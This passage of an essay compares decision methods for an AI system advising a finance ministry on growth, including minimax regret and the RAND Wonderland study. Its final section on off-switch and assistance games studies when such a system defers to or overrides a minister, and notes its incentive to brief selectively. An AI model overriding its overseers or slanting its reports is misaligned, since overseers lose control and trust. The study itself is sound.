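Suppose the credence in fast decoupling is 50%, so that push is really worth 55, hedge 66.25 and restrain 51.25. The system counts the leisure and clean air that restrain would bring but misses the hospitals that would close for lack of tax revenue. It therefore overrates restrain by 20 points, puts it at 71.25 and chooses it. A rule that GDP must grow a little would have excluded restrain, and the system would have chosen hedge, which is worth 15 points more. Van den Bergh himself warns that a smaller market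 economy would put tax-funded services at risk.

Errors like this become more likely to matter as a system compares more policies, because the policy with the highest estimate will often be one whose estimate is too high. A system that searches thousands of possible budgets is more likely to choose one whose benefits it has overestimated than a minister choosing among three is.

A growth floor protects against some mistakes and makes others worse. It helps if the system has overlooked something that growth pays for, but if the system has overlooked damage to rivers, the floor may rule out policies that would have prevented it. Designers who knew whether the system's estimate was too high or too low would correct it, so a constraint is most useful against errors they suspect but can't locate.

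### Aiming for enough

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI. They draw on post-growth economics, a group of views (including degrowth) that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that aligning AI, which means making it behave in line with human intentions and values, requires aligning the economy first, because an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth, and a superintelligent one might do so in ways that harm humanity.

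They propose satisficing instead of maximising. They define this as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without taking any single objective to an extreme. The thresholds come from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring is a social foundation of basic needs and whose outer ring is an ecological ceiling. An AI's task would be to get everyone into the space between the rings. They would also cap resource use, for example by limiting data centres' energy use or the computing power available for AI, so that gains in efficiency don't just lead to more use.

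The paper argues for these proposals but doesn't test them, and it neither builds a satisficing system nor compares one with a maximiser. Its original analyses instead estimate how fast various measures of AI progress double, sketch world GDP under five futures taken from other people's work, and compare 417 occupations by job satisfaction and exposure to automation. On 2013 estimates of exposure, the more exposed jobs were less satisfying, but on 2023 estimates the relationship is very weak and slightly positive. A diagram of AI's effects on the Doughnut shows a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality.

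O'Neill and colleagues also give no evidence that an economy's goal becomes the goal of the AI systems developed in it. A company can train a model to make money without training it to raise GDP. Their warning applies more directly to the ministry's system, whose instructions mention growth.

Satisficing has some appeal in the worked example. Suppose an option is good enough if it scores at least 50 by both the income and environment standards. Push and hedge both pass if decoupling is fast, but only hedge passes if it is slow, so hedge is good enough in either case. The system reaches this answer without an exchange rate between income and nature, which the expected-value approach needs.

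But the answer depends on the thresholds. If good enough means 55, no option passes when decoupling is slow, and the rule gives no guidance. The world is already in roughly this position. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. A system that starts outside the Doughnut needs some priorities to decide which shortfall to reduce first.

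Thresholds also don't prevent extreme behaviour by themselves. A plan that maximises GDP can pass every threshold, and a system told to make passing as likely as possible is still maximising something, namely that probability. The definition does rule out taking any objective to an extreme, but the paper doesn't specify what counts as extreme, so a designer would have to.

### The case for growth as a proxy

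Welfare is hard to measure and harder to forecast, so a system might do more for people by pursuing something simpler that usually goes with it. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay on his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives a moral argument for choosing growth.

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and it is hard to say how to add up the gains and losses. Cowen argues that this difficulty almost disappears when the differences in wealth are large. Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930 for virtually everyone. If so, governments have good reason to choose policies that raise sustainable growth, because these lead to much greater wealth.

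Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. If growth is two percentage points higher, income after about 55 years is three times what it would otherwise have been. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. Cowen thinks that benefits don't matter less just because they come later, so a small lasting rise in growth can outweigh large sacrifices now. He would maximise growth within limits set by absolute human rights.

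Cowen's position is closer to agrowth than his slogan, "economic growth, full steam ahead", suggests. He wants to increase wealth measured as GDP adjusted for leisure, environmental sustainability and other things, and he expects government to protect the environment because civilisation can't last otherwise. He admits that his book gives little guidance on weighing humans against nature. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College, replying to Cowen, agrees that growth deserves priority but wants to know how much of it he should be willing to give up for better community colleges or a higher minimum wage. Kim finds Cowen "maddeningly difficult to pin down" on this.

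Data across countries give some support to the use of income as a proxy. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine a person who will live as a random member of some country's population, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They ask what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States exactly as good as a random life in country $i$, and call that share $\lambda_i$. In the simplest version of their model,

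$$\log \lambda_i = \frac{e_i - e_{US}}{e_{US}}\,u_i + \log\frac{c_i}{c_{US}} + v(\ell_i) - v(\ell_{US}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{US}^2\right)$$

Here $e$ is life expectancy, $u_i$ the value of a year of life in country $i$, $c$ average consumption, $v(\ell)$ the value of leisure, and $\sigma^2$ the inequality of consumption. France had 67% of American income per person in 2005, but longer lives, more leisure and less inequality raised its welfare to 92% of the American level.

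This measure of welfare has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, and 0.96 across 152 countries with cruder data. A system could therefore make a good guess at how well a country's people live from its GDP per person alone.

It would do much worse at choosing a budget. The correlations are so high partly because incomes in the 13 countries differ by a factor of more than 64, while the typical gap between welfare and income is only about 35%. A finance ministry chooses among policies whose effects on GDP are far smaller than the difference between Malawi and the United States. The welfare measure also includes consumption, so some correlation with income is built in.

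Growth rates are closer to what a ministry can affect, and across nine countries the correlation between growth in welfare and growth in income is 0.97. But Indonesia's income per person grew by only 0.4% a year between 1993 and 2006, while its welfare grew by almost 2.7% a year, mainly because people lived longer and consumed more of what the country produced. A system that judged policy by GDP would have missed most of that improvement.

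The measure also leaves out the natural environment, so it can't show whether growth is worth the environmental damage it causes. *Air quality in welfare accounting*, which extends Jones and Klenow's approach to pollution, reports that this omission can make a country's relative welfare look substantially better or worse than it is.

### Whether indifference goes far enough

Supporters of degrowth think that indifference leaves an economy dependent on growth that may not continue. Kallis (2011) starts from the premise that limits on resources and carbon emissions make further growth unsustainable, and asks how an economy could shrink and still be prosperous and stable. If his premise is right, a society that stops caring about growth while its jobs and pensions still depend on it will suffer when growth ends.

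Van den Bergh himself describes one such dependence. As technology raises output per worker, an economy needs fewer workers for the same output, so it has to produce more to keep everyone employed. He proposes taxing carbon and materials more and labour less, which would encourage firms to cut energy use instead of jobs. He also denies that capitalism requires growth, since one firm can expand while another contracts, and people can earn more as their careers advance while those at the top retire.

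The objection has some force when an AI system has few options. If the ministry's system can only move money between existing budget lines, jobs will depend on growth under every plan it considers, so it will tend to recommend growth for the sake of welfare, much as it would have under the original instruction. It can propose changing the tax system only if its designers let it consider that.

Degrowth's supporters also say van den Bergh misdescribes them. In *Degrowth is anything but a strategy to reduce the size of GDP*, on degrowth.info, Kallis expects serious climate policy to slow the economy and a slower economy to emit less. He says the question is how to slow down while securing wellbeing. Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, defines degrowth as a democratically planned and equitable reduction in production and consumption that lowers ecological footprints and secures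 wellbeing.

Parrique's definition still makes lower production part of the plan from the start, so the constraint argument applies to it. The argument mostly doesn't apply to Kallis's version, which forecasts that the economy will slow but doesn't require it to. Van den Bergh similarly expects serious climate policy to reduce growth for some time, possibly until the economy runs without carbon. On this point, he and Kallis differ more about how much to prepare for a slowdown than about what will happen.

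### Disagreement about welfare

Treating growth as a means doesn't settle what the final end is. The ministry's two advisers could both say they care only about welfare, with one meaning mostly income and what it buys, and the other mostly a healthy environment. They would still disagree about whether to push or restrain whenever the credence in fast decoupling was between 7% and 78%.

Researchers who measure welfare also disagree about whether it has kept rising with income. The happiness surveys that van den Bergh cites suggest that welfare in most rich countries stopped rising decades ago. By Jones and Klenow's measure, welfare in the United States, Britain, France and Italy grew faster than income between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, mainly because people lived longer. A system that aimed at reported happiness and one that aimed at consumption-equivalent welfare could therefore draw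 opposite conclusions about whether the same growth was worthwhile.

Cowen's broader idea of wealth has the same difficulty. The Cato Institute's review of his book *Stubborn Attachments* objects that he assumes everyone will agree on what it includes. It appeals to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies when the method uses only people's rankings, without comparing how much each person gains or loses. Jones and Klenow avoid the problem by evaluating every country with a single set of preferences, but that assumes away the disagreement.

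Van den Bergh accepts that agreeing on a replacement for GDP could take decades, if it ever happened. According to an article quoted in degrowth.info's *Agrowth* (2017), he calls a broadly accepted measure of welfare "a distant ideal". He thinks agrowth can do without one because governments can work on problems that almost any measure would count as bad, such as dangerous climate change, high unemployment and extreme poverty, and judge progress on each by its own indicator. This is sensible as long as the indicators improve together. If closing a coal mine would cut emissions but raise local unemployment, someone has to weigh one indicator against the other.

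Aiming at welfare also makes the ministry's system harder to check. If the system aims at growth, the official who reviews its grants can at least compare its forecasts with the national accounts. If it aims at welfare, she must either trust the system's own estimate of how well people are doing or use her own measure, and the ministry may have asked for growth because it had no such measure.

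## Choosing what does tolerably well whichever side is right

A ministry that can't agree on a measure of welfare, or on the chance of fast decoupling, can still look for a robust policy, one that does tolerably well by every measure and in every scenario it takes seriously. An AI system that worked this way would promote growth only as far as such a policy allowed.

Robust decision making turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts list the available strategies, the futures that might occur and the value standards that the parties hold. They then work out each strategy's regret in every combination of future and standard:

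$$R_m(j,f) = \max_{j'} V_m(j',f) - V_m(j,f)$$

Here $V_m(j,f)$ is the score of strategy $j$ in future $f$ by standard $m$, and $j'$ runs over all the strategies. Next they take the most promising strategy and search, usually by computer, for combinations in which its regret is large. They redesign the strategy in light of these failures and search again, until they find no more failures or run out of time or ideas.

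In the worked example there are only four combinations, so nobody needs a computer:

| Option | Fast decoupling, income standard | Fast decoupling, environment standard | Slow decoupling, income standard | Slow decoupling, environment standard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Hedge | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Restrain | 70 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 70 |

Hedge is the best option in only one case, but it never falls more than 20 points short of the best option. The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

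The rule uses no probabilities, but it does compare points across standards, since 70 points of regret by the environment standard count as much as 70 by the income standard. In this example the comparison matters less than it did for expected value. Doubling every environment score raises push's largest regret to 140 and hedge's to 40 and leaves restrain's at 70, so hedge's is still the smallest. No rescaling of the two standards makes hedge lose, although an extreme one can produce a tie.

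### Mapping growth against decoupling

Lempert and colleagues applied the full procedure to nearly the same question as the ministry's, but for the whole world over a century. To generate futures, they adapted Wonderland, a small simulation of output, population and the environment, and divided its world into a rich North and a poorer South. The environment recovers if pollution stays below a threshold, but beyond that its capacity to support people and production falls, slowly at first and then fast. Nobody in the model knows where the threshold is until they have crossed it, so today's governments set a policy without that knowledge, and their successors revise it once they notice damage.

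The model has 43 inputs, including the cost of cleaning up production and how much future governments value nature. The team used it to generate futures varied enough to expose weak strategies, not to forecast.

They mapped these futures with average economic growth over the century on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 4% a year. The vertical axis is the decoupling rate, which here means the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output, from −1% to 5%. In the upper left, production gets cleaner faster than the economy grows, so pollution falls and the problem largely solves itself. In the lower right, the economy grows faster than production gets cleaner, so pollution rises. Countries have combined growth and decoupling in very different ways. While the United States industrialised between 1890 and 1930, output per person grew by about 1.5% a year and carbon emissions per unit of output rose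 by 0.45% a year. China later combined fast growth with fast decoupling, while India's economy became more carbon-intensive in the decades after 1960.

The team scored every future on four measures, which correspond to the ministry's value standards. One measure covers only income and length of life in the North, and another covers them for the whole world. Two "green" versions add the state of the environment, with the same weight as income. Each score is an average yearly rate of improvement. The twentieth century scores 2.1% on the non-green world measure. A regret of one point is roughly the difference between that century and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

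They began with 16 fixed strategies, which raise the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region whatever happens. Slight Speed-Up, which adds one point in both regions, had little regret in almost all the futures mapped when the team counted only income and longevity in the North. But by the world green measure, it failed badly wherever growth outpaced decoupling. Crash Effort, which adds two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but wasted money where decoupling would have kept up with growth anyway. A computer search found that each of the 16 fails badly by at least one measure across a wide range of futures.

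The Global Scenario Group, a team of sustainability researchers, described three families of futures: a continuation of present trends, a slide into barbarism and a deliberate change of values. Slight Speed-Up does well in Wonderland's versions of all three, by all four measures. But a slight change in the assumptions behind the barbarism scenario can make it fail catastrophically, and testing it against only these three scenarios would have missed that.

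### Milestones and a safety valve

No fixed amount of effort suits both ends of the map, so the team turned to adaptive strategies, which specify in advance how policy will change as information arrives. A strategy called No Increase sets a milestone for 2010 and adjusts policy every year to reach it. Lempert and colleagues describe the milestone in their main text as holding emissions per unit of GDP constant. The equations in their appendix are much stricter in a growing economy, because they require pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as output per person grows. Pollution per person then stays constant, and total pollution rises only with population.

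No Increase does well across most of the map. To find where it fails, the team ran searches from 500 random starting points. The worst future they found has very fast growth, an environment that can absorb far more pollution than today's economy produces, and a cost of cleaning up Southern production many times its historical level. The South sticks to its milestone anyway, and its economy collapses. By the world green measure, life gets worse by 7% a year, whereas a strategy with a milestone only for the North would have improved it by 6% a year, a regret of 13 points.

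The next design keeps the milestone but adds a safety valve. If meeting the milestone would cost a region more than 1% of its GDP in any year, the government relaxes the milestone just enough to bring the cost down to 1%. A government could do this by selling firms unlimited pollution permits at a fixed maximum price.

This strategy has small regret in nearly all futures, but the team found one where it, too, does badly. Growth is again fast and the clean-up expensive, but now people's health depends heavily on the environment. The South stops cleaning up when it reaches the cost limit, pollution keeps rising, and waves of epidemics devastate the population. The world green measure falls by 10% a year. The best alternative enforces a loose milestone at any cost, which ruins the Southern economy but prevents the epidemics, and the measure falls by only 2%. The safety valve's regret is therefore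 8 points, though no available strategy does well in this future. Lempert and colleagues call this future perverse because its Southern leaders care nothing about human health, but they add that such futures do occasionally happen. They also suggest that a richer model could include other remedies, such as public health programmes.

### The odds needed to reject a strategy

Lempert and colleagues leave probabilities until the end, whereas a standard analysis would have experts estimate the probability of each future at the start. They ask how likely the futures in which the safety valve fails would have to be before someone should prefer a different strategy. In a sample of 2,278 futures, they found 51 in which the safety valve's regret exceeds two points. The strategy that does best on average across those 51 futures sets fairly loose milestones and enforces them whatever the cost.

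Let $\varphi$ be the odds of any one of the 51 failing futures relative to any one of the other 2,227. The expected regret of strategy $j$ is then

$$E_j = \frac{2227\,E_{j,S} + 51\,\varphi\,E_{j,F}}{2227 + 51\,\varphi}$$

where $E_{j,S}$ is its average regret in the futures where the safety valve succeeds and $E_{j,F}$ its average regret where the safety valve fails. The safety valve has the lower expected regret until $\varphi$ reaches nearly 10. At that point the 51 failing futures have a combined probability of about 18 or 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures are equally likely.

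People on different sides of the growth dispute could use this result without first agreeing on a forecast. Someone who puts the chance of those failures at 5% should accept the safety valve, and someone who puts it at 30% should want strict enforcement. They still disagree, but they know the disagreement is about that probability. The threshold changed when the team allowed for a sudden leap in clean technology. The odds needed to reject the safety valve fell to about five to one, or about 12% in all, and the best alternative became a laxer policy.

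The study is a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues make no policy recommendation. It also leaves out one side of the growth dispute. Every strategy works by making production cleaner. An expensive clean-up slows growth, but none of the strategies is designed to reduce output, so the study compares versions of push and hedge but doesn't test restrain. In the future with the epidemics, a planned contraction might have done better than any strategy tested, and the safety valve's regret there would then be more than 8 points.

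### Climate policy with an unsettled discount rate

RAND's four measures differ in whom and what they count, but they all discount the future at 2% a year. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) treats the discount rate as unsettled.

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. Economists often derive it from a formula due to Frank Ramsey:

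$$\delta = \rho + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the future growth rate of consumption, which is a matter of fact even though nobody knows it. The other two numbers are value judgments. $\rho$ is the rate at which the analyst discounts the welfare of later generations just because they come later, and $\eta$ reflects how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

Small differences in these values have large effects. William Nordhaus, who favoured modest and gradual climate policy, used a $\rho$ of 3%. Nicholas Stern, who favoured deep and rapid cuts in emissions, used 0.1%. If $\eta$ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5% with Nordhaus's figure and 2.1% with Stern's. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts for less than $8,000 today at 5% and more than $120,000 at 2.1%.

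Under this formula, someone who expects growth to continue has a reason to discount later damage, because the people harmed will be richer. Without growth, $g$ is zero, that reason disappears and the rate falls to $\rho$. Two analysts can also reach the same rate from opposite positions. One who gives all generations equal weight, sets $\eta$ at 2 and expects 2% growth gets 4%, as does one who discounts the welfare of later generations by 3% a year, sets $\eta$ at 1 and expects 1% growth.

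DeCanio and colleagues take seven rates, from 1% to 7%, to cover the range in common use. They combine each with six climate models, which differ in how much warming a given amount of carbon causes, and so get 42 possible worlds. For each world they calculate the schedule of emissions cuts that minimises the discounted total of the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. Those 42 schedules and a policy of doing nothing make 43 policies. The regret of policy $A$ in the world with rate $\delta$ and model $M$ is its extra cost over the best policy for that world:

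$$R(A,\delta,M) = \int_0^\infty \big[C(A_t) + D(T_t)\big]\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt \;-\; C^*(\delta,M)$$

where $C(A_t)$ is the cost of the cuts at time $t$, $D(T_t)$ is the damage from warming, and $C^*(\delta,M)$ is the lowest total achievable in that world.

In all nine combinations of cost and damage assumptions tested, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is one designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, it keeps peak warming since 1900–10 below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model is right.

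The answer lies near the low end of the range because, in this model, cutting too little can lead to far larger regrets than cutting too much. Under the middle assumptions, the 2% policy has its largest regret, 0.273, in a world with a 1% rate and the most sensitive climate model, where it cuts too little. Its regret is almost as large, at 0.270, in a world with a 4% rate and the least sensitive model, where it cuts too much. The largest regrets are about 0.4 to 0.5 for policies designed for a 1% rate, roughly 5 to 13 for those designed for 7%, and 44 for doing nothing.

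But the result depends on how one compares regrets across discount rates. A loss of $1 a year forever is worth $100 today at a rate of 1% and about $14 at 7%. Worlds with low rates therefore tend to produce large regrets partly because of discounting itself, and a rule that considers only the largest regret gives those worlds extra influence. One can correct for this by multiplying each regret by its world's discount rate, which converts it into a constant yearly payment of the same value, continuing forever. With the middle assumptions, this moves the choice from a 2% policy to a 3% policy. Comparing points of income with points of nature raises the same difficulty, and neither answer is obviously right.

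DeCanio and colleagues point to other limits of their analysis. They assume a single path for emissions without climate policy, although they consider that path highly uncertain. They vary the cost and damage assumptions by hand instead of including them among the uncertain worlds. Their schedules also let cuts exceed emissions, which would require removing carbon from the air on a scale they call highly speculative.

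They also suggest that minimax regret could help a divided public agree, because it limits how bad the policy can look from anyone's point of view. Lempert and colleagues report that Savage saw problems with using it in groups. One person's view counts as much as a view that millions share, and participants can change the outcome by misstating their views.

### When the credence is a range

Minimax regret ignores how likely each side is to be right, which is a serious drawback if the system knows something about those likelihoods. The system can instead use a set of credences and treat an option as permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one of them.

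Suppose the ministry's system puts the chance of fast decoupling between 30% and 80% and gives the two standards equal weight. Hedge beats restrain throughout that range, so the system can rule out restrain. Hedge is best up to about 74% and push is best above that, so both remain permissible. The system can tell ministers that the evidence counts against holding growth back but doesn't settle whether to cap emissions.

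If ministers want a single answer, the system can compare how far each option falls short of the other across the range. Choosing hedge risks much less, because it trails push by 3 points at 80%, while push trails hedge by about 21 points at 30%.

Doubt about values can make all three options permissible. This happens if the weight on the income standard could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, because restrain narrowly beats hedge when both the weight and the credence are near their lowest. Comparing regrets still favours hedge, because it never trails the best option by more than 7.5 points in expected value, while push can trail by 28 and restrain by 42.

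A system that can't justify one precise probability may find it just as hard to justify the two ends of a range. With equal weights, a range of 30% to 70% would exclude push, and a range of 5% to 80% would bring restrain back. Using a set of credences also makes it harder to decide whether to wait for more evidence.

### What the lists of futures and options decide

Choosing which futures to consider partly replaces a prior, the probabilities that an agent starts with, because leaving a future out amounts to giving it no chance. This matters for robust methods, which are attractive because they seem to need no prior. In DeCanio and colleagues' middle case, deleting the worlds with a 1% discount rate makes the rule select a policy designed for a 3% rate instead of a 2% rate. Anyone who thinks 1% is too low to take seriously can get that result without stating a probability.

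RAND's sample has the same weakness. The team spread its futures evenly between a low and a high value for each input, and chose those limits arbitrarily where data were not readily available. The number of futures in which the safety valve fails, only 51 of 2,278, therefore depends partly on those limits. The threshold of 18 or 19% is more reliable because it depends on the average regrets in each group of futures, not on how many failing futures the sample contains.

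Lempert and colleagues would reply that putting a future on their list only means testing the options against it. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures, since a future that nobody considers can't reveal a weakness, and to remove the implausible ones later if they turn out to matter. This is good advice when people examine each failure and decide what to make of it, but it is dangerous for a system that applies minimax regret automatically. Suppose someone adds a fifth case to the worked example, in which even capped growth ruins the climate, so that push and hedge score 0 and restrain scores 80. Hedge's largest regret rises to 80 while restrain's stays at 70, so the rule switches to restrain, whether the new case has a 40% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

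Regret also depends on which options are considered, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the ministry is also considering a hedge with a stricter cap, which scores 70, 75, 58 and 60 in the four original cases, in the order of the table. Its largest regret is 30, so the ordinary hedge, at 20, remains the better choice. An official then proposes closing all heavy industry at once, which scores 85 if decoupling is slow and the environment standard is right, and 0 in the other three cases. Its largest regret is 100, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the slow, environmental case from 70 to 85, which increases the ordinary hedge's largest regret to 35. The stricter hedge's largest regret stays at 30, so the rule now selects it instead.

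This behaviour is partly defensible, because the new proposal shows that more protection was possible than anyone had thought, so a minister who had chosen the looser cap would have more to regret. But it would be a serious weakness in an AI system that drafts its own list of options, because the system could change its recommendation by adding an option that it would never recommend. The ministry could require the system to report whether its recommendation would change if any one of the rejected options were removed. It could also judge options by fixed minimum scores, which don't depend on what else is on the list, though somebody would then have to choose the minimums.

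### What caution costs

A policy that does tolerably well in every case gives up the chance to do very well in some cases. In the worked example, hedge loses 20 points whenever decoupling is fast and the income standard is right. Minimax regret still selects hedge however strong the evidence becomes. At a 99% credence in fast decoupling, with equal weight on the standards, push has an expected value of about 89 and hedge about 77. Such losses can become very large over time. If a hedge cut annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, incomes after fifty years would be about 22% lower.

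It isn't always clear which policy is the cautious one. No Increase looks like the more careful environmental policy in RAND's study, but its largest regret is 13 points, compared with 8 for the safety valve. Its strict milestone helps if the environment turns out to be fragile, but exposes the poorer half of the world to economic collapse if cleaning up turns out to be very expensive.

A set of credences deals with the first of these problems better than minimax regret does. As evidence accumulates, the set can narrow, and once it lies entirely above 74%, push is the only permissible option. The case for robustness therefore weakens as the range shrinks, and a system that kept hedging after the evidence had become clear would be ignoring that evidence.

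Adaptive strategies can also limit the harm done by too much caution, since a government can loosen a cap that proves unnecessary. They also make an AI system easier for the ministry to oversee, because an official who can't check the system's estimate of welfare can check whether it relaxed a target when the cost passed 1% of GDP. But adaptation works only if people notice trouble in time to act. Wonderland's governments learn where the pollution threshold is by crossing it, and a quarterly review of grants could easily come too late too.

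### Language models as planning assistants

Before analysts can look for ways a strategy could fail, they need a model of the problem, and building one with the people the problem affects takes a long time. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could speed this up. They led ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, which newer models have since overtaken, through four steps. It first turned a plain-language description of a problem into a list of variables, objectives and uncertainties. It then proposed the perspectives of different parties, each with its own decisions and aims, combined those perspectives into a single model, and wrote that model as a Python program that standard software for robust planning can run. Researchers checked the output of every step and asked for corrections.

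They tried this on two hypothetical problems. In one, a town profits from industry and farming that pollute a lake, and the lake suffers irreversible damage if pollution passes a threshold. In the other, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market without knowing how much power it will produce. The model produced acceptable programs for both after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard benchmark with public code, so success there is weak evidence. The electricity problem is a better test because earlier researchers had modelled it in different ways.

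Pei and colleagues told the model to give each party separate objectives and not to merge them into one weighted score. That keeps disagreements about value visible, as RAND's four measures do. The model also suggested whose perspectives to include, and researchers then selected the relevant ones. In a dispute over growth, this selection would matter as much as any later calculation, because the analysis can't measure a policy's regret by a standard that nobody included. If the program for the ministry's budget omitted the perspective of people living beside a polluted river, the search could identify a strategy as robust even though it fails them in every future.

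## Leaving the judgement to people

Every method so far requires someone to decide which value standards count and how much. The fourth view is that the system should leave those decisions, and the resulting judgement about growth, to the people with the authority to make them. The system treats its own objective as uncertain, takes people's choices as evidence about what they want, and stays open to correction. The ministry's system would still forecast and compare budgets, but ministers would choose whether to push, hedge or restrain.

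### Assistance games and the off switch

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They modelled a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the person's payoff, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Earlier methods of inferring people's aims from their behaviour assumed that people act as if nobody were learning from them. This game gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Researchers now call such models assistance games.

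In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the same approach to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, and it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. If she knows $U$, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so the same holds on average:

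$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

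The robot gains by waiting only because her decision tells it something about $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For people who make some mistakes, and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

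$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and her choices closely follow the action's real worth. Designers could make the robot wait more often by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful.

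*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original assumption that the person knows the objective. That is reasonable for hotels, since Alice knows roughly what a comfortable night is worth to her. It is much less reasonable for economic growth. A minister can be certain of her value standard without knowing what pushing growth is worth, because that depends on how fast decoupling will happen.

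### A minister who may be wrong about the facts

Suppose the minister holds the environment standard, is 95% sure that decoupling will be fast, and orders the system to push. The system accepts her standard but puts the chance of fast decoupling at 50%. By the environment standard, the three options have these expected values:

| Option | At her credence of 95% | At the system's credence of 50% |
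|---|---|---|
| Push | 76 | 40 |
| Hedge | 73.75 | 62.5 |
| Restrain | 60.5 | 65 |

The system could simply obey the minister and choose push. If its own credence is better supported than hers, push scores 25 points less than restrain. If hers is better supported, restrain scores 15.5 points less than push. With only those two options, the system should obey only if it thinks the probability that her figure is better is above about 62%. Hedge changes this calculation because it scores within 2.5 points of the best option whichever figure is better. With hedge available, push has the highest expected value only if the system is at least 91% sure that the minister's figure is better, and restrain has the highest only if that probability is below about 16%.

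Alternatively, the system could take only the value standard from the minister, use its own forecast, and restrain spending. It would then judge that it was serving what she cares about. But it would have to know her standard, which it couldn't learn from her order alone. More seriously, she would lose control of the policy, because the system would follow its own forecast whatever she ordered. Any error in that forecast would directly affect the budget.

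A good forecasting record doesn't remove this worry. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that the overall reliability of an agent's check on its own conclusions is no guide to its reliability when it overrules the agent, because those are only the cases where the two disagree. The same reasoning applies to a system that overrules a minister. Suppose the system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the minister is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right only about 69% of the time. That figure would be lower on subjects she knows unusually well.

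The third policy is to tell the minister about the disagreement and wait for her decision. The system would explain that it puts the chance of fast decoupling at 50%, give its reasons, and point out that at this figure her own standard favours restrain. The system estimates that persuading her would gain 25 points, so even a one-in-ten chance of success justifies a delay that loses less than 2.5 points. By the minister's estimate, the delay is the only drawback of listening, and she might learn that she was wrong. The ministry can hedge in the meantime if she agrees.

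*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives this policy some theoretical support. In its version of the game, the person and the AI each see only some of the facts. In one example, the AI has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running 1.0 code on version 1.0 is worth 3, and running 2.0 code on version 2.0 is worth 5. Running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly (−1), and running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer (−5).

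If the AI always asks permission without saying which code it has, they can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. So an AI that serves a perfectly rational person can do better by sometimes acting without asking her. But if the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss.

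The ministry's system may have read thousands of studies, but the minister only has time for a two-page brief, so the system has to leave most of the evidence out. Partial communication has less predictable effects, and Garber and colleagues found cases where allowing a little communication makes the best AI policy less deferential. A system that expects to gain 25 points by persuading the minister also has a reason to include only the evidence that supports its view.

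If the minister reads the brief and repeats her order, the system must obey or override her. It should obey if the order is lawful, on the view that judgement belongs to people. Those who hold this view accept an expected loss of 25 points, by the system's figures, so that the minister can still correct a system whose figures may be wrong.

### What obedience costs

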